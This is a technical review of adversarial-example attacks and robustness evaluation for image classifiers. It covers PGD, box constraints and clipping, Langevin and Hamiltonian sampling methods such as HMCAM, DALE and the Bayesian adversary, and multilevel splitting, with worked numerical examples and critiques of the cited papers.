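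More recent networks show smaller gains. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* explains why long PGD runs can be wasteful. The step size is fixed and the update has no randomness, so a search that returns to an earlier point repeats the same path forever. This often happens on the faces of the box, where the search may alternate between two points.

The paper compares stopping at the first repeated point with jumping to a new random point and continuing, up to 500 steps in total. Across seven networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jumping lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. In one case, it took 14 times as many steps on the images that withstood the attack and lowered robust accuracy by 0.27 points.

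Noise at every step would also break these cycles, though a noisy search could still hover around the same few points. None of these experiments includes such noise, so they don't show whether LASS would find more adversarial examples than PGD with restarts for the same number of gradient computations. On linear classifiers, PGD with restarts has the advantage because PGD reaches the best corner exactly from any start, while LASS stays slightly short of it. Repeated noise should do better only where a search meets further saddle points, as in the theorem by Du and colleagues.

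### Averaging over noisy copies

Averaging addresses a different problem, a loss with many small spikes. A coordinate u with the loss

u + 0.01·sin(1,000u)

shows how it works. Over any useful distance the loss rises with u, but its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1,000u), which swings between −9 and 11. The sign of the slope at a single point is right only 53% of the time.

If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to u and averages the loss, the wave shrinks by a factor of exp(−(1,000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.003 the factor is 0.011, so the slope of the averaged loss stays between 0.89 and 1.11 and always has the right sign. A program can only estimate this slope from m draws, with a random error of about 7.1/√m.

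| Draws per step (m) | Sign is right | Average progress, as a share of the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 | 92% | 84% |

Taking many short steps provides some of the same averaging. A hundred steps with one draw each move the coordinate by about 6 step sizes on average, while one step with a hundred draws moves it by 0.84 step sizes. The short steps have to be small compared with the box, or clipping will undo much of the movement.

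Spikes can also come from randomness inside the network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the result "stochastic gradients" and classes it as a form of gradient masking. An attacker can average over the network's random choices, a method called expectation over transformation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence of this type. The defended network makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and makes predictions from several of its layers. An operation called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, does the same for each class, and keeps the third-highest resulting score for each class.

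Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it extremely spiky. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, though a large local minimum remained. Averaging over many random choices also removed most of the large spikes but left small ones.

They then attacked 100 test images from each dataset at r = 8/255, adding one change at a time. AutoAttack is the set of attacks that Croce and Hein developed.

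| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with averaging | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging, a different loss and other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Replacing CrossMax with a simple mean during the search had a much larger effect than adding averaging. The last row combines up to 100 draws per step with a loss based on logit differences, so it doesn't show how much the extra draws contributed. In a separate test on 32 images, using enough draws was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement.

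Randomness was only part of the problem, because CrossMax also produced misleading gradients that averaging over random choices could not correct. The attackers instead took a better direction from a modified copy of the network, much as Tramèr and colleagues had taken one from other networks.

An earlier version of the evaluation exaggerated the attack's success. It ran several attacks in sequence and centered each attack's box on the previous attack's result, so the total perturbation could far exceed r. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program.

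## Keeping the search inside the box

Clipping has so far kept every coordinate within r of its original value. Image pixels must also stay within the valid input range, usually 0 to 1. How a program enforces these limits affects which adversarial examples it can reach and what happens to the added noise.

### Two constraints, one box

A changed pixel satisfies both constraints exactly when it lies in the interval

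[max(0, x_i − r), min(1, x_i + r)]

where x_i is its original value. The limits on one pixel don't depend on the others, so the permitted images again form a box, though the original may no longer be at its centre. Croce and Hein define the search region of their attacks this way. With r = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can range from 0.4 to 0.6, a pixel at 0.05 from 0 to 0.15, and a black pixel from 0 to 0.1.

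Clipping each pixel to its interval gives the nearest permitted image. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel, so a program can minimise each term separately. The closest value in an interval is the current value if it lies inside the interval, and the nearer end otherwise. Clipping to the radius and the range separately, in either order, gives the same result.

When the limit is on straight-line distance, shrinking the change to fit the limit and then clipping the pixels doesn't always give the nearest permitted point. For example, if the original image is two black pixels, the limit is 1, and the search has reached (−1, 1), shrinking and then clipping gives (0, 0.71), but the nearest permitted point is (0, 1).

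The LASS listing clips each pixel only to within r of its original value. With r = 0.1, it can move a black pixel from 0 to −0.1, which is outside the valid range. Suppose the linear classifier with 3,072 slopes, half +1 and half −1, receives an entirely black image with a margin of 50, and r = 0.03. The best corner of the full box lowers the margin by 92.16, but it puts half the pixels below zero. Valid images can lower the margin by at most 1,536 × 0.03 = 46.08. LASS would therefore count the image as critical, although no valid image in the box changes the class.

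The listing matches the definition by Arpit and colleagues, which has no range limit. They also trained networks on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as real images, and these inputs can start outside the pixel range. The interval above would be empty for an input at −0.5 with r = 0.3. But the ratio LASS measures is not a lower bound on the share of images with a *valid* adversarial example nearby.

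Programs that rescale their inputs have to rescale the limits too. If a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.2, the valid range becomes −2.5 to 2.5 and the radius becomes 5r.

Carlini and Wagner round pixels to whole brightness levels only at the end of the search. If rounding weakens the attack, they try moving one pixel at a time to a neighbouring whole level, a method that never failed in their tests.

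### One pixel, several methods

With r = 0.1, the pixel with an original value of 0.05 has an interval from 0 to 0.15. The search has moved the pixel to 0.03, and the next step, including noise, would change it by −0.05, to −0.02.

| Method | Pixel after the step | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping after the step | 0 | The pixel sits exactly on a face |
| Clipping inside the loss | 0 | The stored value is −0.02, where the slope is zero |
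| Box-constrained L-BFGS | 0, if the objective falls all the way there | Each step needs more computation |
| Change of variables with tanh | 0.0045 | Later steps get shorter |
| Reflection | 0.02 | The pixel moves away from the face |
| Rejection | 0.03 | The pixel doesn't move |

Clipping after each step works well for plain gradient steps but can interfere with momentum, which adds a share of earlier steps to the current one. Suppose each step keeps 90% of the previous velocity and adds a push of 1. After ten steps that push a pixel against a face of the box, its velocity is 6.5 even though it isn't moving. If the slope then changes sign, the pixel stays on the face for four more steps. Croce and Hein avoid this by calculating momentum from the difference between successive clipped points, which is zero for a pixel that hasn't moved.

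With clipping inside the loss, the program stores an unrestricted value for each pixel and clips it only when evaluating the network. Carlini and Wagner warn that the search can get stuck when a stored value is far outside the range, because small changes to it don't affect the network. Noise can help because this flat region affects one pixel at a time, whereas escaping the plateau in the previous section required thousands of coordinates to move together. With noise of standard deviation 0.067, a single draw brings a stored value of −0.02 back above zero 38% of the time.

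Box-constrained L-BFGS builds the limits into the choice of step. It estimates the curvature of the objective from recent changes in the gradient, then looks for the minimum of the resulting approximation within the box. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* used it to minimise

c|δ| + L(x + δ, t)

where δ is the change to the image, t is the class the attacker wants, and every pixel of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. There is no radius, because the first term already penalises distance. If darkening the example pixel lowers the loss by 1 per unit, the solver takes it to 0 when c = 0.5 and leaves it at 0.05 when c = 2.

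The paper looks for the smallest c that produces the target class, but this is probably a slip. Since c multiplies the distance, the largest c that still works gives the closest adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the method as reliable, but say it takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. The method adds no noise, so it stops immediately if the objective's gradient is zero at the start.

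Reflection folds the part of the step that overshoots back into the box, so −0.02 becomes 0.02. Rejection cancels any step that would leave the box. If a program rejects the whole step whenever one coordinate would leave, it will hardly ever move in a large image. With 3,072 coordinates that each have an independent 1% chance of leaving, the chance that all of them stay inside is about 4 in 10^14. Canceling the step only in the coordinates that would leave avoids this.

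### The tanh change of variables

Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

x' = ½(tanh w + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x' always lies between 0 and 1 and never needs clipping. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) still uses this formula. Scaling tanh to each pixel's allowed interval also enforces the radius, and gives the 0.0045 in the table above.

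By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to w is its slope with respect to x' multiplied by

dx'/dw = ½(1 − tanh² w) = 2x'(1 − x')

This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.01. For a black or white pixel it is zero, and w would have to be infinite. The change of variables therefore creates zero gradients even if the network's own gradients are all nonzero.

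Carlini and Wagner avoid the infinite values by scaling with ½ + ε instead of ½, where ε is a tiny positive number. The larger factor has to apply to tanh w alone, as in ½ + (½ + ε)·tanh w, because multiplying all of tanh w + 1 by it would still leave black pixels at w = −∞. With ε = 10^−6, a black pixel starts at w = −6.9, where the change of variables multiplies its gradient by 0.000002.

Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, and Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner used, largely compensates for it. But a step in w still hardly changes a pixel near black or white. With steps of 0.01 in w, brightening a black pixel to 0.1 takes about 580 steps, while brightening a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh also rounds to exactly ±1 once |w| exceeds about 9, and then the pixel cannot change at all.

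In practice, the method worked about as well as clipping after each step. Carlini and Wagner tested three approaches on 1,000 attacks against handwritten digits, with up to 10,000 steps for each of 20 settings of a constant. The table gives the average straight-line distance to the adversarial example for their best loss. Every attack using that loss succeeded.

| Target class | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
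|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

With three losses based on softmax probabilities, the change of variables succeeded in 44% to 55% of cases for random target classes, compared with 71% to 74% for clipping after each step, although clipping also made much larger changes to the images. The change of variables may have succeeded less often because the small tanh factor multiplies a softmax gradient that is already tiny. Most pixels in these digits are black, so they start where the factor is smallest.

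The same amount of noise in w changes grey pixels a lot and black ones hardly at all. A Langevin sampler that works in w has to correct for this by adding −2·tanh w to the gradient of the log density. Without the correction, a sampler meant to draw uniformly from the box would wander towards infinite w, leaving most pixels nearly black or white.

### What clipping does to noise

Gaussian noise on a black pixel is negative half the time, and clipping sets negative values to 0. With r = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.067, the pixel stays at 0 in 50% of cases, goes to 0.1 in 7%, and lands in between in 43%. A random start has the same problem if a program draws it from −r to r and then clips to the valid range. Drawing it directly from the permitted interval avoids this.

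Clipping also biases the noise, making the average change to the black pixel +0.025 instead of zero. In an entirely black image with 3,072 inputs and slopes of +1 or −1, this raises the margin by about 15 on average if 60% of the slopes are positive. Zero-mean noise can therefore change a linear score on average when dark or bright images are clipped.

Repeated noise with clipping piles up on the faces of the box, even for mid-grey pixels. Suppose the gradient is zero everywhere and each step adds noise of standard deviation s to a pixel whose interval is 2r wide. In the long run, the share of time the pixel spends exactly on one of its two faces is approximately

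1.41s / (2r + 1.17s)

by a standard result on random walks. The table applies this to r = 0.1 and an image with 3,072 inputs.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Time a pixel spends on a face | Average number of pixels on a face |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 34% | 1,043 |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 205 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 22 |

The clipped search puts many coordinates exactly on the faces of the box, where a uniform sampler would never land. This error disappears only as the step size goes to zero. A uniform sampler would still often come close to a face, because a box with 3,072 dimensions has so many. At a uniformly random point, there is a 95% chance that at least one coordinate is less than a thousandth of the box's radius from a face.

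Reflection does not have this problem when the gradient is zero. Folding a symmetric step back into the interval makes a move from a to b exactly as likely as one from b to a, so the uniform distribution stays uniform for any step size. The same holds for rejection. When the gradient is nonzero, both methods need further corrections to be exact at finite step sizes.

### Convergence of projected and reflected sampling

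Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015), in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, proved that clipped Langevin steps do approach the right distribution if the steps are small enough. The target density is proportional to exp(−f(x)) inside a convex region and zero outside, and the update is

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k − (h/2)·∇f(x_k) + √h·η_k )

where h is the step size, η_k is standard Gaussian noise and Π, as in PGD, returns the point to the region.

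The theorem assumes that f is convex, that its gradient has length at most L, and that this gradient changes at a rate of at most M. The region contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside a ball of radius R. To bring the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event) below ε, the number of steps has to be of the order of

- R⁶n⁷/ε⁸ for a uniform target, and
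- R⁶·max(n, RL, RM)¹²/ε¹² for other targets,

apart from logarithmic factors. A box scaled to a radius of 1 has R = √n, so the uniform case needs about n¹⁰/ε⁸ steps. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^43.

The true requirement for a uniform target on a box must be far lower, because the coordinates move independently, but it is still high. To keep the chance of finding any coordinate on a face to at most 0.1, the noise in each step has to be about 20,000 times smaller than the radius. With steps that small, a random walk takes several hundred million steps to get from the centre of the box to a face.

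Bubeck and colleagues also compared projected Langevin with hit-and-run, a sampler that picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on that line within the region. The two gave similar estimates of the volume of boxes with 10 to 100 dimensions. Hit-and-run was slightly more accurate, and projected Langevin was usually a little faster. From a corner, hit-and-run may take a very long time to pick a line that enters the box, whereas a single projected step moves about half the coordinates off their bounds if there is no gradient.

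Their proof treats clipping as an approximation to a reflected process in continuous time, in which the boundary pushes the point back just enough to keep it inside. Clipping does this at each step. Folding the overshoot back inside differs from clipping at finite step sizes, but approaches the same process as the steps shrink. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also uses projection to simulate a reflected sampler.

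*Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (Lamperski, 2020) drops the assumption that f is convex, which is unrealistic for a neural network, but still requires the gradient of f to change at a limited rate ℓ. For a target proportional to exp(−b·f(x)), the error after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/4)·(log T)^(1/2), so halving it takes somewhat more than 16 times as many steps. The error is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a point on a face of the box counts as nearly correct if the target has points just inside.

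The constants in this bound can grow exponentially with D²ℓb, where D is the distance between opposite corners of the box. Convergence is fast if D²ℓb is below 8. With 3,072 inputs, D² is 123 at r = 0.1 but only 0.017 at r = 0.3/255, so ℓb can be about 7,000 times larger in the smaller box and still meet this condition. *Non-Reversible Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2025) also cites a result that shrinking the region speeds up mixing. For regions with flat faces, such as boxes, *Constrained Langevin Algorithms with L-mixing External Random Variables* (2022) improves the bounds to match the best ones for unconstrained sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

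Lamperski proves that the continuous reflected process converges exponentially, without assuming that f is convex. Mane and Boukardagha (2025), in *Convergence of Reflected Langevin Diffusion for Constrained Sampling*, give a simpler rate under a stronger assumption. If f curves upwards by at least m in every direction and its gradient changes at a limited rate, the distance between the process's distributions from two different starts shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt), and both approach the target restricted to the region.

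They point out that the reflected process avoids the bias of projecting finite steps, but their practical algorithm replaces the hard limit with a force that pulls stray points back in proportion to how far out they are. A pixel at −0.02 might return only to −0.01 on the next step, so an attacker would still have to clip the result. *Sharp hypocoercive convergence estimates for underdamped Langevin dynamics with specular reflection* (2026) studies samplers with momentum that bounce off the boundary, and notes that researchers have studied these much less.

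These guarantees do not cover LASS, because its steps are not true Langevin steps, and their smoothness assumptions also rule out ordinary ReLU networks. *Reflected Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for non-differentiable targets. The method follows the gradient of a smooth reference function and rescales both the drift and the noise at each point to recover the intended distribution.

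### When piling up at corners helps

For a linear score, the most damaging point in the box is a corner, so clipping moves the search where an attacker wants it. The table shows how much sign steps of 0.025 without noise lower the margin for the earlier classifier with 3,072 slopes of +1 or −1. In this example, r = 0.03, no pixel is near 0 or 1, and the image starts with a margin of 80.

| Method | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
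|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 76.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Reflection | 76.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Rejection | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

Only clipping finds the adversarial example. Reflection moves every coordinate away from its face of the box on the second step, and the search then alternates between two points. Rejection leaves every coordinate 0.005 short of its face.

Deep networks can be close enough to linear for this advantage to matter. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images in two datasets to its adversarial example. The logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They chose these lines because the attack had succeeded along them, so the result is weaker evidence about other directions in the box.

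This piling up also distorts estimates of how often random noise changes the class. Suppose the margin is 3 instead of 80. At a uniformly random point in the box, the shift in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.96, so the class changes about 0.09% of the time. A clipped random walk whose noise is two thirds of the radius spends so much time on the faces that the standard deviation rises to about 1.22. Counting class changes along that walk would give about 0.7%, roughly eight times the correct value, and running the walk longer would not reduce the error.

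## Sampling adversarial examples from a distribution

The attacks described so far search for one point in the box with a high loss. A sampler instead draws many random perturbations, favouring those with a higher loss. Its output can show where in the box adversarial examples lie and how common they are.

### A density with a temperature

Let δ be the perturbation. The usual target density is

π(δ) ∝ exp(L(x + δ, y) / τ) inside the box, and 0 outside

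where ∝ means "proportional to", L is the loss on the originally predicted class y, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. If one perturbation has a loss 1 higher than another, its density is 2.7 times as high at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as high at τ = 0.1.

Langevin dynamics draws from this density by adding noise to gradient steps. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the noise keeps the samples from all collapsing onto the peaks of the density. One coordinate u is enough to work out how much noise the method needs. A step of size α moves each point up by αL′(u), and the noise has standard deviation s. In the long run, the upward flow from the gradient has to balance the spread from crowded places to emptier ones:

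αL′(u)·π(u) = (s²/2)·π′(u)

Dividing by π(u) gives (ln π)′ = 2αL′/s², so π is proportional to exp(2αL/s²). This matches the target if s² = 2ατ. The full update is therefore

δ_(t+1) = Π( δ_t + α∇L(x + δ_t, y) + √(2ατ)·η_t )

where η_t is standard normal noise and Π clips to the box. The balance is exact only for very short steps.

As τ falls to zero, the density concentrates on the points with the highest loss in the whole box, and as τ grows, it approaches the uniform distribution. Setting τ = 0 in the update gives plain gradient ascent, which can stop at a stationary point or a merely local maximum. A low τ therefore guarantees a high-loss point only if the sampler runs long enough to converge to the density.

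With many inputs, the temperature τ has a large effect. For the linear classifier with 3,072 slopes of +1 or −1, r = 0.03 and a margin of 50, using the negative margin as the loss makes the inputs independent under π. Each input then moves in the direction that reduces the margin by r·(coth(r/τ) − τ/r) on average. The table is for a perfect sampler.

| Temperature | Average fall in the margin | Chance that one draw changes the class |
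|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89.1 | practically 1 |
| 0.01 | 61.9 | practically 1 |
| 0.015 | 49.5 | about 24% |
| 0.02 | 40.4 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | practically 0 |

The box contains vastly more points with ordinary margins than points near the best corner. Unless the temperature is low enough to outweigh that difference, even a perfect sampler almost never draws an adversarial example.

### Is LASS a Langevin method?

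LASS shares the general form of the Langevin update but breaks the link between its noise and a target density.

LASS takes the sign of the gradient, which discards its magnitude, and lets the user choose the step size α and the noise scale β separately. In a Langevin sampler, halving the step size reduces the noise by a factor of √2. Halving α in LASS while keeping β fixed would instead double the implied temperature, β²/(2α).

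For the default settings, that formula gives 0.2² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.08. On a linear classifier whose slopes are all +1 or −1, the sign equals the gradient of the negative margin, so using it makes no difference. A perfect sampler at τ = 0.08 and r = 0.3 would move each coordinate 73% of the way to the correct face on average and never put one exactly on it. LASS moves coordinates 96% of the way and leaves about 88% of them on the face, because its steps are too long and it clips them.

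Finally, LASS stops at the first point that changes the class. A sampler would keep going, discard its early points and record many later ones. LASS is therefore a noisy search and does not sample from a known distribution. This doesn't invalidate a count of critical samples, which requires only one adversarial example per data point.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with accumulated momentum

Four methods published between 2018 and 2024 applied sampling to neural networks. Their accuracy figures are now outdated, but their designs show what sampling can contribute.

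Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current point as a puck sliding over a landscape. The puck has potential energy U = −ln π, which is low where the density is high, and kinetic energy K, which depends on its momentum v. Each round has three parts:

1. Draw a new random momentum.
2. Let the puck slide for several steps, alternately updating its momentum from the gradient and its position from the momentum.
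3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U + K. Otherwise stay at the old point.

The third part, the Metropolis–Hastings step, corrects only the errors that come from moving in finite steps, because exact motion would keep H constant. If those errors raise H by 2, for example, the program accepts the move 14% of the time.

*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapted this scheme to produce a series of adversarial examples. Its method, HMCAM, starts at the original image with zero momentum. Each inner step updates running averages of the gradient and its square. It then moves every pixel by the sign of the average gradient, with a step size that depends on the average square, and returns the image to the box. After a set number of steps, HMCAM applies the acceptance rule,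 resets the momentum to zero and starts the next round.

HMCAM's published acceptance rule uses exp(H_new − H_old), which has the wrong sign for a density of exp(−H). HMCAM also uses the loss as the potential energy, although a search for high losses needs the negative of the loss. These two sign errors cancel for the position, so moves that raise the loss are more likely to be accepted. The momentum term still has the wrong sign, so moves that end with more momentum are also more likely to be accepted, when they should be less likely.

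A more serious problem is that HMCAM never draws a random momentum, so the path from any given point is always the same. Only the decision to accept or reject the path's endpoint is random. After a rejection, the program repeats the same path. If the gradient at the original image is zero, HMCAM never moves. It is closer to a momentum attack with periodic resets than to a sampler.

Wang and colleagues also describe FGSM and PGD as special cases of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. If K = |v|, the position update is a step along the sign of the momentum, and setting the momentum equal to the current gradient gives the FGSM formula. They treat PGD from several random starts as parallel, independent chains. The formulas match, but by their own comparison neither attack has a Metropolis–Hastings step or draws random momentum, so nothing guarantees that the points follow a chosen density.

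The experiments include a useful control called AI-FGSM, a version that makes one run of 100 steps. HMCAM makes two runs of 50, so both compute 100 gradients. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against CIFAR-10 networks at r = 2/255, using the attacked network's own gradients.

| Network | PGD | PGD with momentum | AI-FGSM | HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 98.12% | 98.93% | 98.76% | 98.76% |
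| VGG16 | 80.55% | 83.64% | 86.76% | 93.29% |
| ResNetXt | 96.60% | 98.02% | 97.65% | 97.75% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.34% | 97.83% | 96.49% | 96.39% |

The second run made a clear difference only on VGG16. Within a run, HMCAM's step size never recovers after large gradients reduce it, so resetting it for the second run may itself explain the gain.

The paper puts more weight on transfer, where adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. Over the 16 network pairs tested, HMCAM succeeded 1.0 percentage points more often than AI-FGSM on average, and AI-FGSM 2.1 points more often than PGD with momentum. Most of the improvement over PGD with momentum therefore came from how the method averages gradients and sets its steps.

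HMCAM's lead over PGD was larger with fewer steps. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network trained to resist them, HMCAM succeeded 17.29% of the time after 10 steps, compared with 5.48% for PGD. After 100 steps, HMCAM succeeded 35.07% of the time and PGD 31.04%. This test did not include AI-FGSM, so it is unknown how much of HMCAM's lead came from the repeated runs.

### Dual adversarial learning

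Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, used sampling to train networks. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each image. They show that one can instead optimise over densities of perturbations, and they derive the best density as

λ(δ) = max(0, L(x + δ, y) − μ) / γ

The density is nonzero only for perturbations with a loss above μ, and γ scales it to integrate to one. The proof limits how concentrated the density can be. As that limit loosens, γ approaches zero and μ approaches the maximum loss, so the density concentrates on the highest-loss perturbations.

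Since the right μ and γ are unknown, their algorithm, DALE, sets μ = 0 and aims for a density proportional to the loss. Its update is

δ ← Π( δ + α·sign(∇ln L + √(2ατ)·ξ) )

where ξ is noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Taking the logarithm of the loss doesn't change the gradient's signs, so at τ = 0 this is exactly PGD. The algorithm's listing leaves out the sign and adds the noise to the step directly. The difference matters where the gradient is zero. With the noise inside the sign, every coordinate moves by a full α in a random direction, however small the noise is.

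Because L = exp(ln L), sampling from a density proportional to L requires a temperature of τ = 1. At the step size Robey and colleagues used for their PGD baseline, α = 2/255, the Langevin noise would then have a scale of √(2α) = 0.125, four times the radius of the box. They found that robust accuracy began to fall once the noise scale exceeded 0.0001, and they used that value for CIFAR-10. They also omitted the Metropolis–Hastings step. In practice, DALE ran at almost zero temperature and was much closer to PGD than to a sampler of its stated density.

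In the 3,072-input example, sampling the stated density exactly would have been useless for finding adversarial examples. With the cross-entropy loss, a draw from a density proportional to the loss would change the class with a probability below 1 in 10^172. The loss is about 42 at the best corner and 2 × 10^-22 at the original image, but such corners are too rare for even this ratio to make drawing one likely.

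DALE did well as a training method in 2021. The table compares it with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, for different numbers of steps per training image. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Steps in training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 48.3% | 51.4% |

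The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because DALE also uses a different loss to find perturbations and adds the loss on unchanged images to its training objective, with a weight that adjusts during training. When Robey and colleagues fixed that weight at values from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy was between 45.7% and 49.5%, below the 49.8% of the strongest competing method. The adaptive weight therefore explains at least part of the gain. DALE also took 47% longer per pass through the data than PGD training.

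The 2021 paper states that DALE outperforms the best earlier methods. The results support the more modest claim in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) that DALE performs similarly to those methods and in some cases better.

### The Bayesian adversary

Ding and colleagues use the density exp(γL) inside the allowed region, so their γ is 1/τ. They call the adversary Bayesian because it starts from a uniform prior over perturbations and updates it with a factor that is larger for higher losses. They equate the case γ = 0 with the usual worst-case attack, but this must be a slip, because γ = 0 gives the uniform distribution and the worst case is the limit of large γ.

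The paper proposes two attacks that run projected Langevin steps from a random start. The sample attack returns the last point, and the mean attack returns the average of all points visited. The published update adds α∇L and noise of size √(2α)/γ. By the derivation above, the noise should have size √(2α/γ), so the published noise matches the stated density only when γ = 1.

Ding and colleagues also built a training method, Abram, that moves a set of sampled perturbations while it updates the network. A faster version, mini-batching Abram, gives each perturbation a different image. The table shows the accuracy of the trained networks under each attack, with r = 0.1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and r = 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

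| Data and training method | No attack | Sample attack | Mean attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Abram | 92.41% | 92.43% | 92.42% | 78.24% |
| Digits, mini-batching Abram | 99.28% | 99.29% | 99.28% | 95.86% |
| Digits, FGSM | 99.44% | 99.44% | 99.44% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10, mini-batching Abram | 65.35% | 62.52% | 63.72% | 11.22% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 55.61% | 55.83% | 55.81% | 43.65% |

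The sampling attacks had almost no effect, while PGD reduced the accuracy of one network by 54 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the temperature explains why sampling was so ineffective. With γ = 0.001, a perturbation that raises the loss by 10 is only 1% more likely than one that leaves it unchanged, so the target distribution is practically uniform.

For the digits, γ was 1,000, which should strongly favour high losses. The likely problem is that these attacks follow the raw gradient, which is tiny when the network is confident. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it always moves by a full step. The published formula also makes the noise about 32 times too small at this γ. With a step size of 0.1, the noise would be less than half a percent of the radius, so the search would barely move. Taking the sign of the gradient stops LASS from being a proper sampler but makes it a stronger attack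 on confident networks.

### Replacing the box with a distance penalty

Recent work has kept Langevin sampling but often replaces the box with a gradual penalty on distance. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes the target as a product of two densities:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c·L(x′, t)) · exp(−D(x, x′))

The first factor favours inputs that the network assigns to a chosen class t, and the second favours inputs close to the original. The negative logarithm of the product is cL + D plus a constant, much like the sum that box-constrained L-BFGS minimised in 2013. A sampler returns many low points of that sum instead of the single one an optimiser returns.

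*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the second factor for different distances. Squared straight-line distance gives a Gaussian distribution, and the sum of absolute changes gives a Laplace distribution. A box corresponds to a penalty that is zero inside it and infinite outside.

A gradual penalty may fail to keep samples close when the input has many dimensions. Suppose D is the L-infinity distance, c is 0 and the pixel values have no other limits. The volume at distance ρ grows as ρ^(n−1), so the typical distance of a draw is n, or 3,072 for a small colour image. Reducing it to 0.03 would require a penalty about 100,000 times as strong. Counting critical samples with such a method would therefore require checking whether each draw lies inside the box.

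*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the same idea to networks whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, and adjusts the steps using scores from a limited number of queries to the attacked network. This can produce more natural-looking changes, but it does not test whether a small box contains an adversarial example.

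### Multilevel splitting and the probability of a label change

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a random point in the box changes the predicted class. If points are drawn uniformly, this probability is the share of the box's volume that adversarial examples occupy.

The obvious estimate is to draw N random points and count the class changes, but it needs far more than 1/p draws to measure a small probability p accurately. Adaptive multilevel splitting instead breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

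1. Draw N random points from the box and compute their margins.
2. Find the margin that the lowest tenth of the points are at or below. This is the new level, but it never goes below zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of points at or below the level.
4. Discard the other points and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the box or rises above the level.
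6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero or the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

If the probability of sampling an adversarial example is one in a million, the method needs about six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability of about one in ten. The random steps matter because copies of the same point would otherwise add no information. The method needs only the network's scores, so it can continue where the gradient is zero. It gets stuck in regions where the margin is constant, because it can't rank the points there.

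Webb and colleagues first tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. An exact program had already determined that 172 of 500 properties had violations and 328 did not. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, while plain random sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical run of multilevel splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

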